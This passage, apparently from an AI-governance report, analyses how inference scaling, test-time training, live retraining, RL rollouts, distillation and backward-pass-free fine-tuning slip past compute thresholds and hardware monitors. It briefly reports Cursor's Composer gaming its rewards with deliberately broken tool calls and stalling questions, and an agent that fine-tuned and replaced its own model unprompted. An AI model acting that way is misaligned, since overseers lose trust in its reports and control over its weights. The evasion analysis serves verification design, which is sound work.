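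Ord wrote when reports from the leading companies suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains. His point about thresholds doesn't depend on those reports, because inference could substitute for training whether or not training kept growing. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues similarly that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. He finds that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the former American order don't account for inference.

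The compute needed for extra inference limits how widely it can be used. For the model with 10^11 weights, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2×10^14 FLOP. Using 10,000 times as much inference takes 2×10^18 FLOP, or ten million tokens, for a single problem. Three million such answers would use as much compute as the original training run, so a company could not offer this much inference to everyone. Ord makes the same point about copies of a model. If each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

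Using this much inference is more practical for a few important problems. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, which by their figures perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week. That is enough for 5,000 of these ten-million-token answers at full speed, but far fewer in practice, because generating tokens one at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of Ord's argument, gives the example of a thief who steals a model's weights and wants help with a chemical or biological weapon. The thief doesn't need to serve millions of users, and if inference can substitute for training, more models become good enough to be worth stealing.

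The revised version is also more cautious about the law. The essay said inference was "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but the revision says only that it complicates them. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that used a lot of training compute. Many techniques also plateau after a few orders of magnitude, after which more compute doesn't help until researchers find a better method. Ord notes that o3 had already used 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model without levelling off. He adds that the code of practice for the EU AI Act requires developers to account for inference compute, which partly fills the gap that Ansari describes.

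### Evidence from 2026

Experiments support the general claim, but the gains are uneven. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested larger token budgets, repeated submissions, and compression of the model's working text so that it could continue for longer. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity and on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). Repeated submissions helped broadly, but the benefit of larger budgets, outside feedback and parallel attempts varied by benchmark.

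Even within one field, the gain from extra inference spending depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs by security agents to calculate how each would have scored if its budget had run out earlier. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending because the agents could explore for longer, run more commands and recover from more setbacks. On a defensive benchmark, where agents investigate an attack from its traces, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results, because finding the right evidence mattered more than continuing to search. If that pattern is general, cheap inference would help attackers more than defenders.

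The gain from using more tokens also depends on the model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model identified only as Model E regularly used up its whole token allowance, yet a substantially larger allowance made almost no difference to its success on Cybench. Other agents gained from using more tokens on the same benchmark, but Model E seems to have used its tokens without making progress.

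These results are hard to reconcile with a single exchange rate between inference and training. A coefficient of 0.7 may be reasonable for a capable model on tasks with many steps and a clear test of success, but the coefficient for Model E on Cybench would be close to zero. Ord's formula is therefore more useful as a warning about what some models can do than as a way to calculate a legal threshold. A threshold that counted inference would also have to apply to each use of a model, since the same model can use few tokens on one question and ten million on the next.

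### When inference on a weaker model is safe

Verification would be much simpler if verifiers could ignore how much inference an operator runs, and for some models they probably can. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, is an open model from Meta that anyone has been able to download since late 2024. Running it on a million chips would produce a vast amount of text but wouldn't give it abilities it lacks. If it fails at an essential step of a dangerous project on every attempt, and can't recognise a correct step, more attempts won't help. A verifier could then let operators run the model as much as they liked and concentrate on checking that they ran nothing else.

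Model E's results fit this argument, but they also show that it depends on the model levelling off well below the dangerous ability, even with a large budget, good notes and suitable tools. An ordinary benchmark score can't establish that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that many evaluations use one restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the test's budget more than the model's ability. It recommends reporting ability as a function of inference compute, which a verifier would need to see before approving a model for unlimited use.

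Training for long reasoning also matters because it teaches a model to use a large inference budget. A 2024 Llama model that answers more or less directly is therefore a better candidate for unlimited inference than a reasoning model trained with the same compute. Ord suggests that a rule could apply to models with reasoning training starting at 10^24 FLOP and to other models starting at 10^26 FLOP, though he concedes that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds attractive.

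The argument fails for a model that is already dangerous at ordinary budgets. If the model can help someone break into networks, running more copies means more break-ins, and if it would pursue harmful aims of its own, more copies give it more opportunities. The argument also fails for models that can do useful AI research, which Plan A puts in its extreme tier, because their output can lead to a more capable successor. It may fail even for a weak model if the operator can use the model's answers as training data elsewhere.

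Approval would also need to expire, so that models are retested from time to time even though their weights have not changed. Notes from stronger models, better tools and new search methods can all raise the level at which an old model stops improving, and Ord observes that companies are developing such methods quickly.

### What a hardware monitor sees

With any of these methods, the chips run forward passes on unchanged weights. Examples in the prompt lengthen the prefill and enlarge the KV cache. An agent that improves its notes makes more calls to the model and saves a small text file. Longer reasoning takes more decode steps, run in sequence or in parallel. No chip runs a backward pass, and no gradients travel between copies of the model. The weight change that corresponds to a prompt is, as Dherin and colleagues put it, "never performed on the hardware". Snapshots taken before and after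 would both show the approved weights, and a check that the outputs came from the approved model would succeed.

The amount of computation changes, but it is a poor guide to how much the model has gained. Long notes add less computation than their length suggests, because a server can reuse the cache from earlier requests. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache. Longer reasoning uses much more compute, but so does serving more customers. Ten thousand parallel attempts at one problem, each of 1,000 tokens, take the same 2×10^18 FLOP as answers of that length to ten thousand customers, so an inspector could not distinguish the two with a power meter.

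## What changes when a deployed model updates its own weights?

Prompts, notes and longer reasoning improve a model's answers without changing its weights. Test-time training updates some of the weights during use, on the material the model is working on. The chips then run backward passes and optimizer updates as well as forward passes, so this is training by the most basic definition, even in the middle of a customer's request. How much it matters for a limit on training depends mostly on what the operator does with the changed weights afterwards.

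### A layer that trains while it reads

An ordinary attention layer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the time per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent models such as Mamba compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which keeps the time per token constant but loses detail. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the weights of a small model as that state, and trained them on the text as it arrived.

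The layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q from the current token, as attention does. The small model f tries to predict v from k, and the loss is its squared error:

ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖².

The layer then takes one gradient step, replacing W with W − η∇ℓ(W), and outputs f(q; W). It resets W for each new text, so no updates carry over. The rest of the network stays fixed during use, including the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. Developers train those matrices beforehand in the ordinary way, which in effect determines what the layer learns from a text.

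Suppose a test-time training layer uses f(k; W) = Wk, with W starting at 0 and η = 0.1, and learns from the two earlier in-context learning examples, in which 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4. On the first token, the error is −2 and the gradient is 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4, so W becomes 0.4. On the second, the layer predicts 0.8 instead of 4, so the gradient is 2 × (−3.2) × 2 = −12.8 and W becomes 1.68. For a query of 3, the output is 5.04. If the layer computes both gradients at W = 0 instead, they are −4 and −16, W becomes 2, and the output is 6, the same as the linear attention layer's. In this simple case, linear attention and test-time training differ only in the weights at which they compute the gradients.

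The working version falls between the two. Sun and colleagues group tokens in batches of 16 and compute all the gradients in a batch at the weights left by the previous batch. A mathematical shortcut gives the same outputs without computing every intermediate gradient and makes training more than five times as fast. They also describe W as a hidden state rather than a parameter of the network. This wording could matter in law because the MIRI draft defines training as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. An operator could argue that W is more like a KV cache, and the match with linear attention would support that argument. A treaty would do better to name such layers and specify how its rules apply to them.

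The experiments used models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the new layers predicted about as well as Mamba. On longer texts, their predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens into the text, while Mamba's stopped improving after 16,000. The more powerful of the two versions was slow because moving data in and out of memory took so much time.

### Compressing a long document into the weights

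*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) applied the idea to a nearly standard language model. Its attention layers cover only the previous 8,000 tokens. To retain information from earlier text, the model trains on what it reads, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. It takes one gradient step about every 1,000 tokens, or about 128 steps over a 128,000-token document. It also trains on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch.

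The updates change only the MLP layers (the small networks that follow attention) in the last quarter of the model's blocks. In a version with 760 million weights, 88 million could change. Updating fewer layers left too little room to store a long text, and updating twice as many helped little more. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass through a quarter of the blocks takes about half as much compute as the forward pass, so reading with updates takes roughly 3ND FLOP instead of 2ND.

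The model also has to be prepared during pretraining to benefit from updating itself. The developers treat each training text as if a user had supplied it, let the model update its weights as it processes the text, and adjust the starting weights to improve the predictions it makes along the way. In a toy experiment, a model without this preparation improved only slightly when it updated itself.

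The prepared model, which had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens, used longer texts as well as a model with full attention did, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster on an H100. But it was poor at exact recall, finding a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Pretraining on short texts was also 3.4 times slower, which Tandon and colleagues call a significant limitation. A company that needs exact quotations from long contracts would have little use for the current model, but its speed gives operators a commercial reason to run backward passes while serving customers.

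### How long a change lasts

Test-time training has usually reset the model after each prediction. Tandon and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot arm watched its workstation through a camera and improved much more without the reset. Today's camera images resemble yesterday's, so what the system learned yesterday still helps. The same is probably true of an assistant that works for one person for months, and if so, operators will want to keep the updates.

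The main obstacle to a deployed model updating its own weights is forgetting, because learning new material tends to damage what a network already knows. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, November 2025) presented Google's attempt to reduce this problem. The full paper, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. A standard language model has only the two extremes, since attention takes in every new token and the MLP layers never change after pretraining. The proposed design replaces each MLP layer with a chain of MLP layers, each updated at its own interval.

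One layer in the chain might update every thousand tokens, another every hundred thousand and a third every ten million. The fast layer would adapt to the current document and soon lose what it learned, while the slow layer would build up knowledge over weeks of use. If an update erases something useful from one layer, a slower layer may still hold it and can pass it back. Only a small share of the weights changes at any moment, which limits the extra computation. An operator can also initialize the chain from the MLP layers of an ordinary pretrained model. A model that a verifier approved with fixed weights could therefore start updating itself without a new pretraining run.

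Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for a model of this kind, called Hope, including on continual learning and long texts. They conclude that such models have no clear border between training and use, and that pretraining is just in-context learning with an enormous context. This is mathematically reasonable, since the same equations describe a layer that updates every thousand tokens and one that updates every ten million. But a rule can still separate the two by limiting how long a change may last, just as a speed limit sets a cutoff on a continuous scale. Behrouz and colleagues also point out that what a model learns in today's test-time training disappears once the context is gone.

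### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system whose weight updates are meant to last. Given a new passage, the model lists facts and implications that follow from it. The system fine-tunes an adapter on this list, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it again. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write better training material for itself.

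Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using passages from a set of reading-comprehension questions. Without the passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the score reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When trained on 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8%, higher than every alternative.

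In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples each, choosing how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. It solved none from the prompt alone. Fine-tuning based on its choices succeeded 20% of the time before the model had undergone reinforcement learning and 72.5% of the time afterwards. Zweiger and colleagues tested only eight puzzles, picked because the model could solve them with the right settings, so the 72.5% is weak evidence of how well it would do on puzzles in general.

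The updates do not yet accumulate well. As the model learned new passages, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse, though it did not collapse. Teaching the model to write good updates was also slow, because the system had to spend 30 to 45 seconds fine-tuning and testing a model for each candidate list. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five candidates per passage, require 500 of these tests, which take four to six hours if run one after another. But once the model has learned to write good updates, each further update is a small LoRA job.

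*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any procedure a system can execute to make its future version better at a task. This includes changes to the weights and to the software around the model, but a rule on training would cover only changes to the weights. A self-edit also doesn't need a researcher to set it up. In controlled experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent doing routine maintenance fine-tuned and replaced the model it ran on, without any instruction to do so.

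### Training on one problem

Sometimes the operator wants one answer and has no further use for the changed weights. Google's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on those first. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to one open research problem at a time.

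The system starts with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model makes 512 attempts at the problem, a program scores them, and the system updates a LoRA adapter to make the best attempts more likely. It repeats this 50 times, with later attempts building on earlier solutions. The goal is one record-setting attempt, however many others fail, whereas standard reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. The system therefore weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate.

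Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with the best human solutions and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with its weights fixed. The table covers three problems in mathematics and two competitions to write faster GPU kernels, the low-level programs that AI models run on.

| Problem | Best human | Fixed weights, 25,600 attempts | Weights updated during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
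| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 (microseconds) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| MLA kernel on an MI300X (microseconds) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

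The system set new records on the first two mathematics problems, on the TriMul kernels, in a programming contest and in a biology task. On the second inequality, it fell short of the 0.9610 that Google's AlphaEvolve had reached with fixed weights, and on the MLA kernel it did not beat the best human. The gap between the last two columns overstates the effect of the weight updates alone, because the 25,600 independent attempts did not build on each other. With fixed weights, the model still beat the previous Erdős record, but the same number of attempts on the kernels left it far behind the human winners.

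These gains took very little compute. With an average of 19,000 tokens per attempt, a run processes about 4.9×10^8 tokens. By the 6ND formula, that is about 3.5×10^20 FLOP, even counting all 120 billion weights, and the run cost around $500. Under the MIRI draft, an operator could do 28 such runs before reaching the 10^22 FLOP at which training needs approval. The final weights are a by-product that an operator could delete without losing anything of value, because the solution is a short piece of code or a list of numbers. A rule based on what happens to weights would not cover that solution.

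### Retraining on live use

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains a model on what its customers do with it and sends the result back to all of them. It began with Tab, the model that suggests code as a programmer types, and in March 2026 it described the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle begins by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions. Software turns users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed reply, into rewards. The company then adjusts all of the model's weights, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

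In a comparison on live users, the gains were modest. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the wait for an answer fell by 10.3%. But a five-hour cycle allows more than 1,700 versions a year, so small gains can add up if later updates keep producing them.

The model also picked up unwanted habits. Because Cursor had been leaving failed tool calls out of the training data, Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making a deliberately broken call when it expected to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. These problems matter to a verifier because a model that passed its safety tests in January may behave differently by February after training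 on live use. The tests that Cursor describes check for regressions before each release, not for dangerous capabilities, and a thorough dangerous-capability evaluation would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle.

The operator, not Composer, decides when to retrain, so this is continual learning by the system as a whole. Cursor is also considering versions for particular organisations, which would split one shared model into several that learn separately.

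Public documents do not settle whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI update the weights of their leading models between announced releases based on live use. In December 2025, Tandon and colleagues wrote that most AI systems stay static after deployment, and Behrouz and colleagues made a similar claim about language models. Cursor's Composer is the clearest public exception. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding. Cursor built it on an open model, Kimi K2.5, so a company can evidently bring a model close to the frontier in one field without having pretrained it.

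### A fleet that learns from its users

Suppose a company serves the model with 10^11 weights from the earlier examples to 10^8 users. The fleet processes 10^13 tokens a day, or 100,000 per user, and trains on 1% of them. The training takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 6×10^22 FLOP a day.

Serving all the tokens takes 2×10^24 FLOP a day, so the training adds only 3% to the fleet's total. Cursor describes a few billion tokens per five-hour cycle, or tens of billions a day, so the example is perhaps a few times larger in tokens.

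If the company combines all the updates in one shared model, that model receives the full 6×10^22 FLOP every day. If it keeps a separate copy or adapter for each user, each copy or adapter receives 6×10^14 FLOP a day, from about 1,000 tokens of that user's text. The table shows the time to reach various limits, counting only training after release. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the last two limits as the thresholds for the European Union and for California and New York.

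| Limit | One shared model | One user's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval under the MIRI draft) | 4 hours | 46,000 years |
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI limit for existing models) | under 2 days | 460,000 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI limit for new models) | 17 days | 4.6 million years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 167 days | 46 million years |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 4.6 years | 460 million years |

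The chips run the same number of backward passes on the same text whether they update one shared model or a separate copy for each user. The shared model collects all the results in one set of weights, so each day's training builds on the last and draws on every user's experience. A user's copy learns one person's habits and vocabulary, which may be convenient for that person but brings the copy no closer to being a new frontier model.

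If the company discards every update at the end of the session, even less training accumulates. A session in which the model trains on 100,000 tokens takes 6×10^16 FLOP, and the next session starts from the original weights. After a year, the company has performed more than 2×10^25 FLOP of training and still has the model it started with. Under an agreement that added up all the training FLOP in a data centre, this would breach every limit in the table except the last.

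Counting compute separately for each set of weights gives more sensible results. A model's total would be all the compute used to produce its current weights, including the original training run. With that run's 6×10^24 FLOP included, the shared model would pass the European threshold after about 67 days instead of 167.

A FLOP spent learning from live use may improve a model less than a FLOP spent on pretraining, because users' sessions resemble each other. A model presumably learns little from its ten-millionth request to fix a spreadsheet formula. But live use also provides data on how people react to the model's work, which ordinary web text doesn't, so in fields like programming a FLOP of live learning could improve the model more. The 17 days in the table is therefore not an estimate of how long a deployed model would take to gain the abilities of a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

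### Discarded, kept or merged

| What happens to the update | Examples | Training that builds up in one set of weights | Treatment under a training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | layers that train while reading; training on one problem | none after the session | approve the starting weights and the update procedure; limit each session |
| Kept per user | an adapter for each customer; SEAL, if each user had a copy | 6×10^14 FLOP a day in the fleet example | permit below a small allowance; prohibit combining |
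| Merged into a shared model | Composer | 6×10^22 FLOP a day in the fleet example | count in full; approve again at intervals |

The MIRI draft's definition of training, taken literally, covers every row of the table, but the draft's thresholds would exempt most discarded and per-user updates. The compute thresholds in existing laws are also too high to cover these updates. Plan A is stricter because it allows only outputs from an approved model to leave its inference data centres. A model that trains while reading a long document no longer has the approved weights halfway through, so it would fail this check unless the approval also covered the procedure for changing the weights.

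Discarded weight updates could reasonably count as inference if evaluators tested the model after it had trained on long and unhelpful texts, and if compute per session were limited. The tests would be needed because the starting weights alone no longer determine the model's behaviour, and the limit because a session that ran for months on thousands of chips would amount to a training run. Training on a single problem takes 3.5×10^20 FLOP, so the limit would have to be well below 10^22 FLOP to affect it, and a limit low enough to do so might also catch ordinary long sessions on a very large model. A model with 10^12 weights takes 6×10^18 FLOP to read a million-token document, which leaves some room between ordinary sessions and training on single problems. There would be less room if agents started to work through hundreds of millions of tokens in one session.

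Updates kept for each user are harder to classify. Storage restricts them to small changes. Hu and colleagues reported an adapter size of 35 megabytes for GPT-3. At that size, adapters for 100 million users would take up 3.5 petabytes, while full copies of the model would need 20 exabytes. No evaluator can test 100 million variants, so approval would have to rely on testing samples and limiting how far an adapter may move the model from its approved behaviour. Fine-tuning with little compute can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so a FLOP allowance protects much better against a build-up of general ability than against this kind of tampering.

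Any number of users, from one to all of them, can share a set of weights. If the company in the example gave each of 100 large organisations its own version, as Cursor is considering on a smaller scale, each version would receive 6×10^20 FLOP of training a day. Under the MIRI draft, each would need approval after 17 days and reach the limit for existing models after 167. A rule that exempted "personalised" models without limiting how many users may share one would exempt these versions too.

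Merged updates are training in the full sense, and a limit on training should count them from the first day. The count should be cumulative, because an operator that restarted it with each new version could stay below any threshold. In the example, a five-hour cycle uses about 1.25×10^22 FLOP, just enough to need approval under the MIRI draft, and an operator with a slightly smaller fleet or a four-hour cycle could avoid needing approval every time. Under Plan A, the retraining would have to take place in an R&D data centre. The cap on outgoing data allows 18 gigabytes in five hours, and the model takes up 200 gigabytes, so frequent releases of the full weights would need an exception. Releasing a 35-megabyte adapter would take 35 seconds under the cap.

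An operator can also move an update from one row of the table to another later. It can save changes that it promised to discard, or average many users' adapters and add the result to the shared model, although averaging may lose much of what each adapter learned. If the operator has kept the conversations, it doesn't need the adapters, because it can train on the text later. The verifier must therefore know what happens to the changed weights and the stored text, which requires checking physical traffic and auditing the updates.

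Shared notes can also combine what a system learns from different users, without any training. If the fleet added lessons from every user's sessions to a single file and included that file with every request, this would probably change what the service can do more than 10^8 adapters would if each had only learned one customer's writing style.

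## How much of training is itself inference?

A developer that trains openly, on declared chips, still spends much of the run doing inference, because several common training methods learn from text that a model has written. Generating that text requires prefill and decode, as it does in a chat service. The most important case is reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training language models.

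### One turn of the reinforcement-learning loop

Each step begins with a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The current model writes several answers, or rollouts, for each task. A program then scores them, for example by checking the final number or running the code against tests. When no program can judge an answer, another model does. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) points out that a grading model needs only a forward pass over the finished answer, so scoring usually takes a negligible part of the step. But *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) warns that slow software tests or judge models can delay the whole loop.

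The training software then works out how much each answer should count. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer with the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update then make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute.

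Finally, the training chips send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next batch begins. Each update changes the model, so it has to write new answers at every step.

Developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model with 106 billion weights using standard inference servers and added a command to them for loading new weights. Gholipour and colleagues list some differences from ordinary serving. The slowest answer in a batch can delay everything else, and the server's probabilities for each token have to agree with those in the training software.

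### Shares of time, chips and operations

Generation takes most of the training time when answers are long. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a lower figure for the 16,000-token limit, up to 70% of computational resources.

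Generation takes a smaller share of training time for short answers and small models. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that it took at least half the training time for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Gholipour and colleagues measured a share of 49% on requests recorded from a production service, and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

For its large INTELLECT-3 run, Prime Intellect assigned 44 machines to generation and 16 to updates, so 73% of the chips did inference. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier large run in which generation took about 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, or 82% of the total.

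Inference's share of a training run can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in time, chips or FLOP. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, so if a developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP. Generation can still take most of the time, because it is limited by memory bandwidth.

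Generation takes a larger share of the FLOP when the developer discards rollouts. At 2N FLOP per generated token and 6N per trained token, INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 would mean that the model generated 13 to 14 tokens for every token it trained on. Jaghouar and colleagues say that only a small subset of rollouts carries a strong learning signal. But the ratio could also be that high because they counted what the chips could have computed, including idle capacity. They expect the ratio to grow as developers move to harder tasks, where a model needs more attempts to succeed once.

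### Generators far from the trainer

Rollout generation and weight updates don't have to happen in the same building. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion weights, and a central cluster performed all its updates while contributors around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines. After each step, relay servers sent out 62 gigabytes of new weights, which took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, a full batch of checked rollouts was ready about 22 minutes after the broadcast finished. The central cluster also took about 22 minutes per step, and it worked on older rollouts in the meantime, so its chips were rarely idle.

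This works because a model can learn from answers that a slightly older version of itself generated. INTELLECT-2 allowed a delay of two steps, and Jaghouar and colleagues think four or five would reduce idle time even more. The run improved the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition only slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

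For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect ran generation and weight updates in one cluster. The servers load new weights in the middle of a rollout and continue generating, so a single rollout may come from several versions of the model. Without loading weights mid-rollout, each step would have taken more than twice as long.

Other developers have run weight updates and rollout generation on separate chips. *TensorHub* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 chips in one data centre updated a model with 9 billion weights while 8 chips in another, optimised for inference, generated the rollouts. A full step took about a minute. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system called ROSE that borrows chips from serving customers when it needs more rollouts. Sending updated weights to the generators also takes less bandwidth than their size suggests. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient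 Distributed RL* (2026) reports a live test over the public internet that cut the data sent by a factor of more than 100 by transmitting only the weights that had changed.

An inspector who visited only the second of TensorHub's data centres would find inference chips running inference software, with no backward passes. The evidence of training would be the new weights arriving every minute and the rollouts going back to the first site. A check that the chips ran only approved models would detect the training, because each set of weights would be too new to have been approved.

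### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Unlike rollouts in reinforcement learning, this text can come from a model whose weights no longer change.

INTELLECT-3 provides enough numbers for a rough estimate of how the compute divides. Before its reinforcement learning, the model trained on about 217 billion tokens of examples, from datasets containing reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open Chinese model, had written. R1 has the same design as DeepSeek-V3 and uses 37 billion weights per token, while INTELLECT-3 uses 12 billion. If R1 wrote all the text and nobody discarded any of it, the two stages took

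generation: 2 × 3.7×10^10 × 2.17×10^11 ≈ 1.6×10^22 FLOP

training: 6 × 1.2×10^10 × 2.17×10^11 ≈ 1.6×10^22 FLOP.

Half the compute was inference, because the teacher model was enough larger than the student to offset the usual three-to-one ratio of training compute to inference compute. If the dataset makers kept only one in four of the teacher's answers, inference took 80% of the compute.

One company can also train on data that another generated. For this stage of INTELLECT-3's training, Prime Intellect only had to download datasets that NVIDIA and other organisations had already published. In July 2025, Prime Intellect also released a dataset of its own, SYNTHETIC-2, which contains four million reasoning traces that contributors had generated together.

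In another form of distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher computes its own probability for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that this kind of training needs samples from the current student and tolerates little delay, so the generators need new weights often. For a student with 10^10 weights and a teacher with 10^11, each token takes 2×10^10 FLOP for the student to generate, 2×10^11 for the teacher to process and 6×10^10 for the student to train on. Inference makes up 79% of the total, mostly because the teacher is much larger than the student.

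Synthetic data from an approved model is harder for a verifier to deal with than rollouts. The operator could run the model on fixed weights for years, and every check on those chips would correctly show inference on an approved model. Someone trains on the generated text later, on whatever chips they choose. To know whether an answer will go to a customer or into a training set, the verifier has to follow the text after it leaves the chips.

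Rollouts can also be used to train other models. Developers normally discard them after each update, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record of what the model learned, alongside the weights. If a fresh copy of the model can relearn its skills from them, an operator that deletes a forbidden model but keeps its rollouts loses very little.

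### Training without a backward pass

An operator can also fine-tune a model with forward passes alone. MeZO, a method from 2023, shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction z and measures the loss, then shifts them equally far the other way and measures it again. If the size of the shift is ε, the slope of the loss along z is approximately

[L(W + εz) − L(W − εz)] / 2ε.

The method then moves the weights along z in proportion to this slope. For example, if a model has one weight W, starting at 0, and a loss of (W − 2)², then with ε = 0.1 and z = 1 the two losses are 3.61 and 4.41. The slope is −0.8/0.2 = −4, the same gradient that a backward pass would give. But in a model with billions of weights, the slope along one random direction gives very little information about the slopes in other directions, so the method needs many more steps. It needs hardly any more memory than inference,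 because the program can recreate z from a short random seed instead of storing it.

In evolution strategies, the operator runs many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, on the same tasks, scores their answers, and moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well. Researchers widely believed that this would not work for models of modern size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of the method to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, adjusting all of them.

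Giving each copy its own change to every weight is expensive. For a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, each change consists of 16.8 million random numbers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL that builds the change from two thin matrices, much as LoRA does:

E = ABᵀ/√r.

With a rank r of 1, the two thin matrices contain 8,192 numbers. The chips can multiply by the shared matrix as usual and add a small correction for each copy. By a simple count of operations, this takes less than 0.1% more work than ordinary inference. The combined update adds up the changes from many copies, so it is not restricted to low rank.

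In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated how much accuracy the thin matrices lose. In a simplified model, the extra random error at a width of 4,096 is only 0.098%. They also developed a version that tests each direction once instead of twice, and compared it with EGGROLL in fourteen fine-tuning experiments, giving both methods the same amount of time. The new version did significantly better in eleven and significantly worse in none.

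The largest model in those experiments had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. Fine-tuning also suits random search better than pretraining does. A pretrained model already gets some answers right, so the scores can show which copies are better. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone could pretrain a large model this way. A test that relies on detecting a backward pass would miss this kind of fine-tuning.

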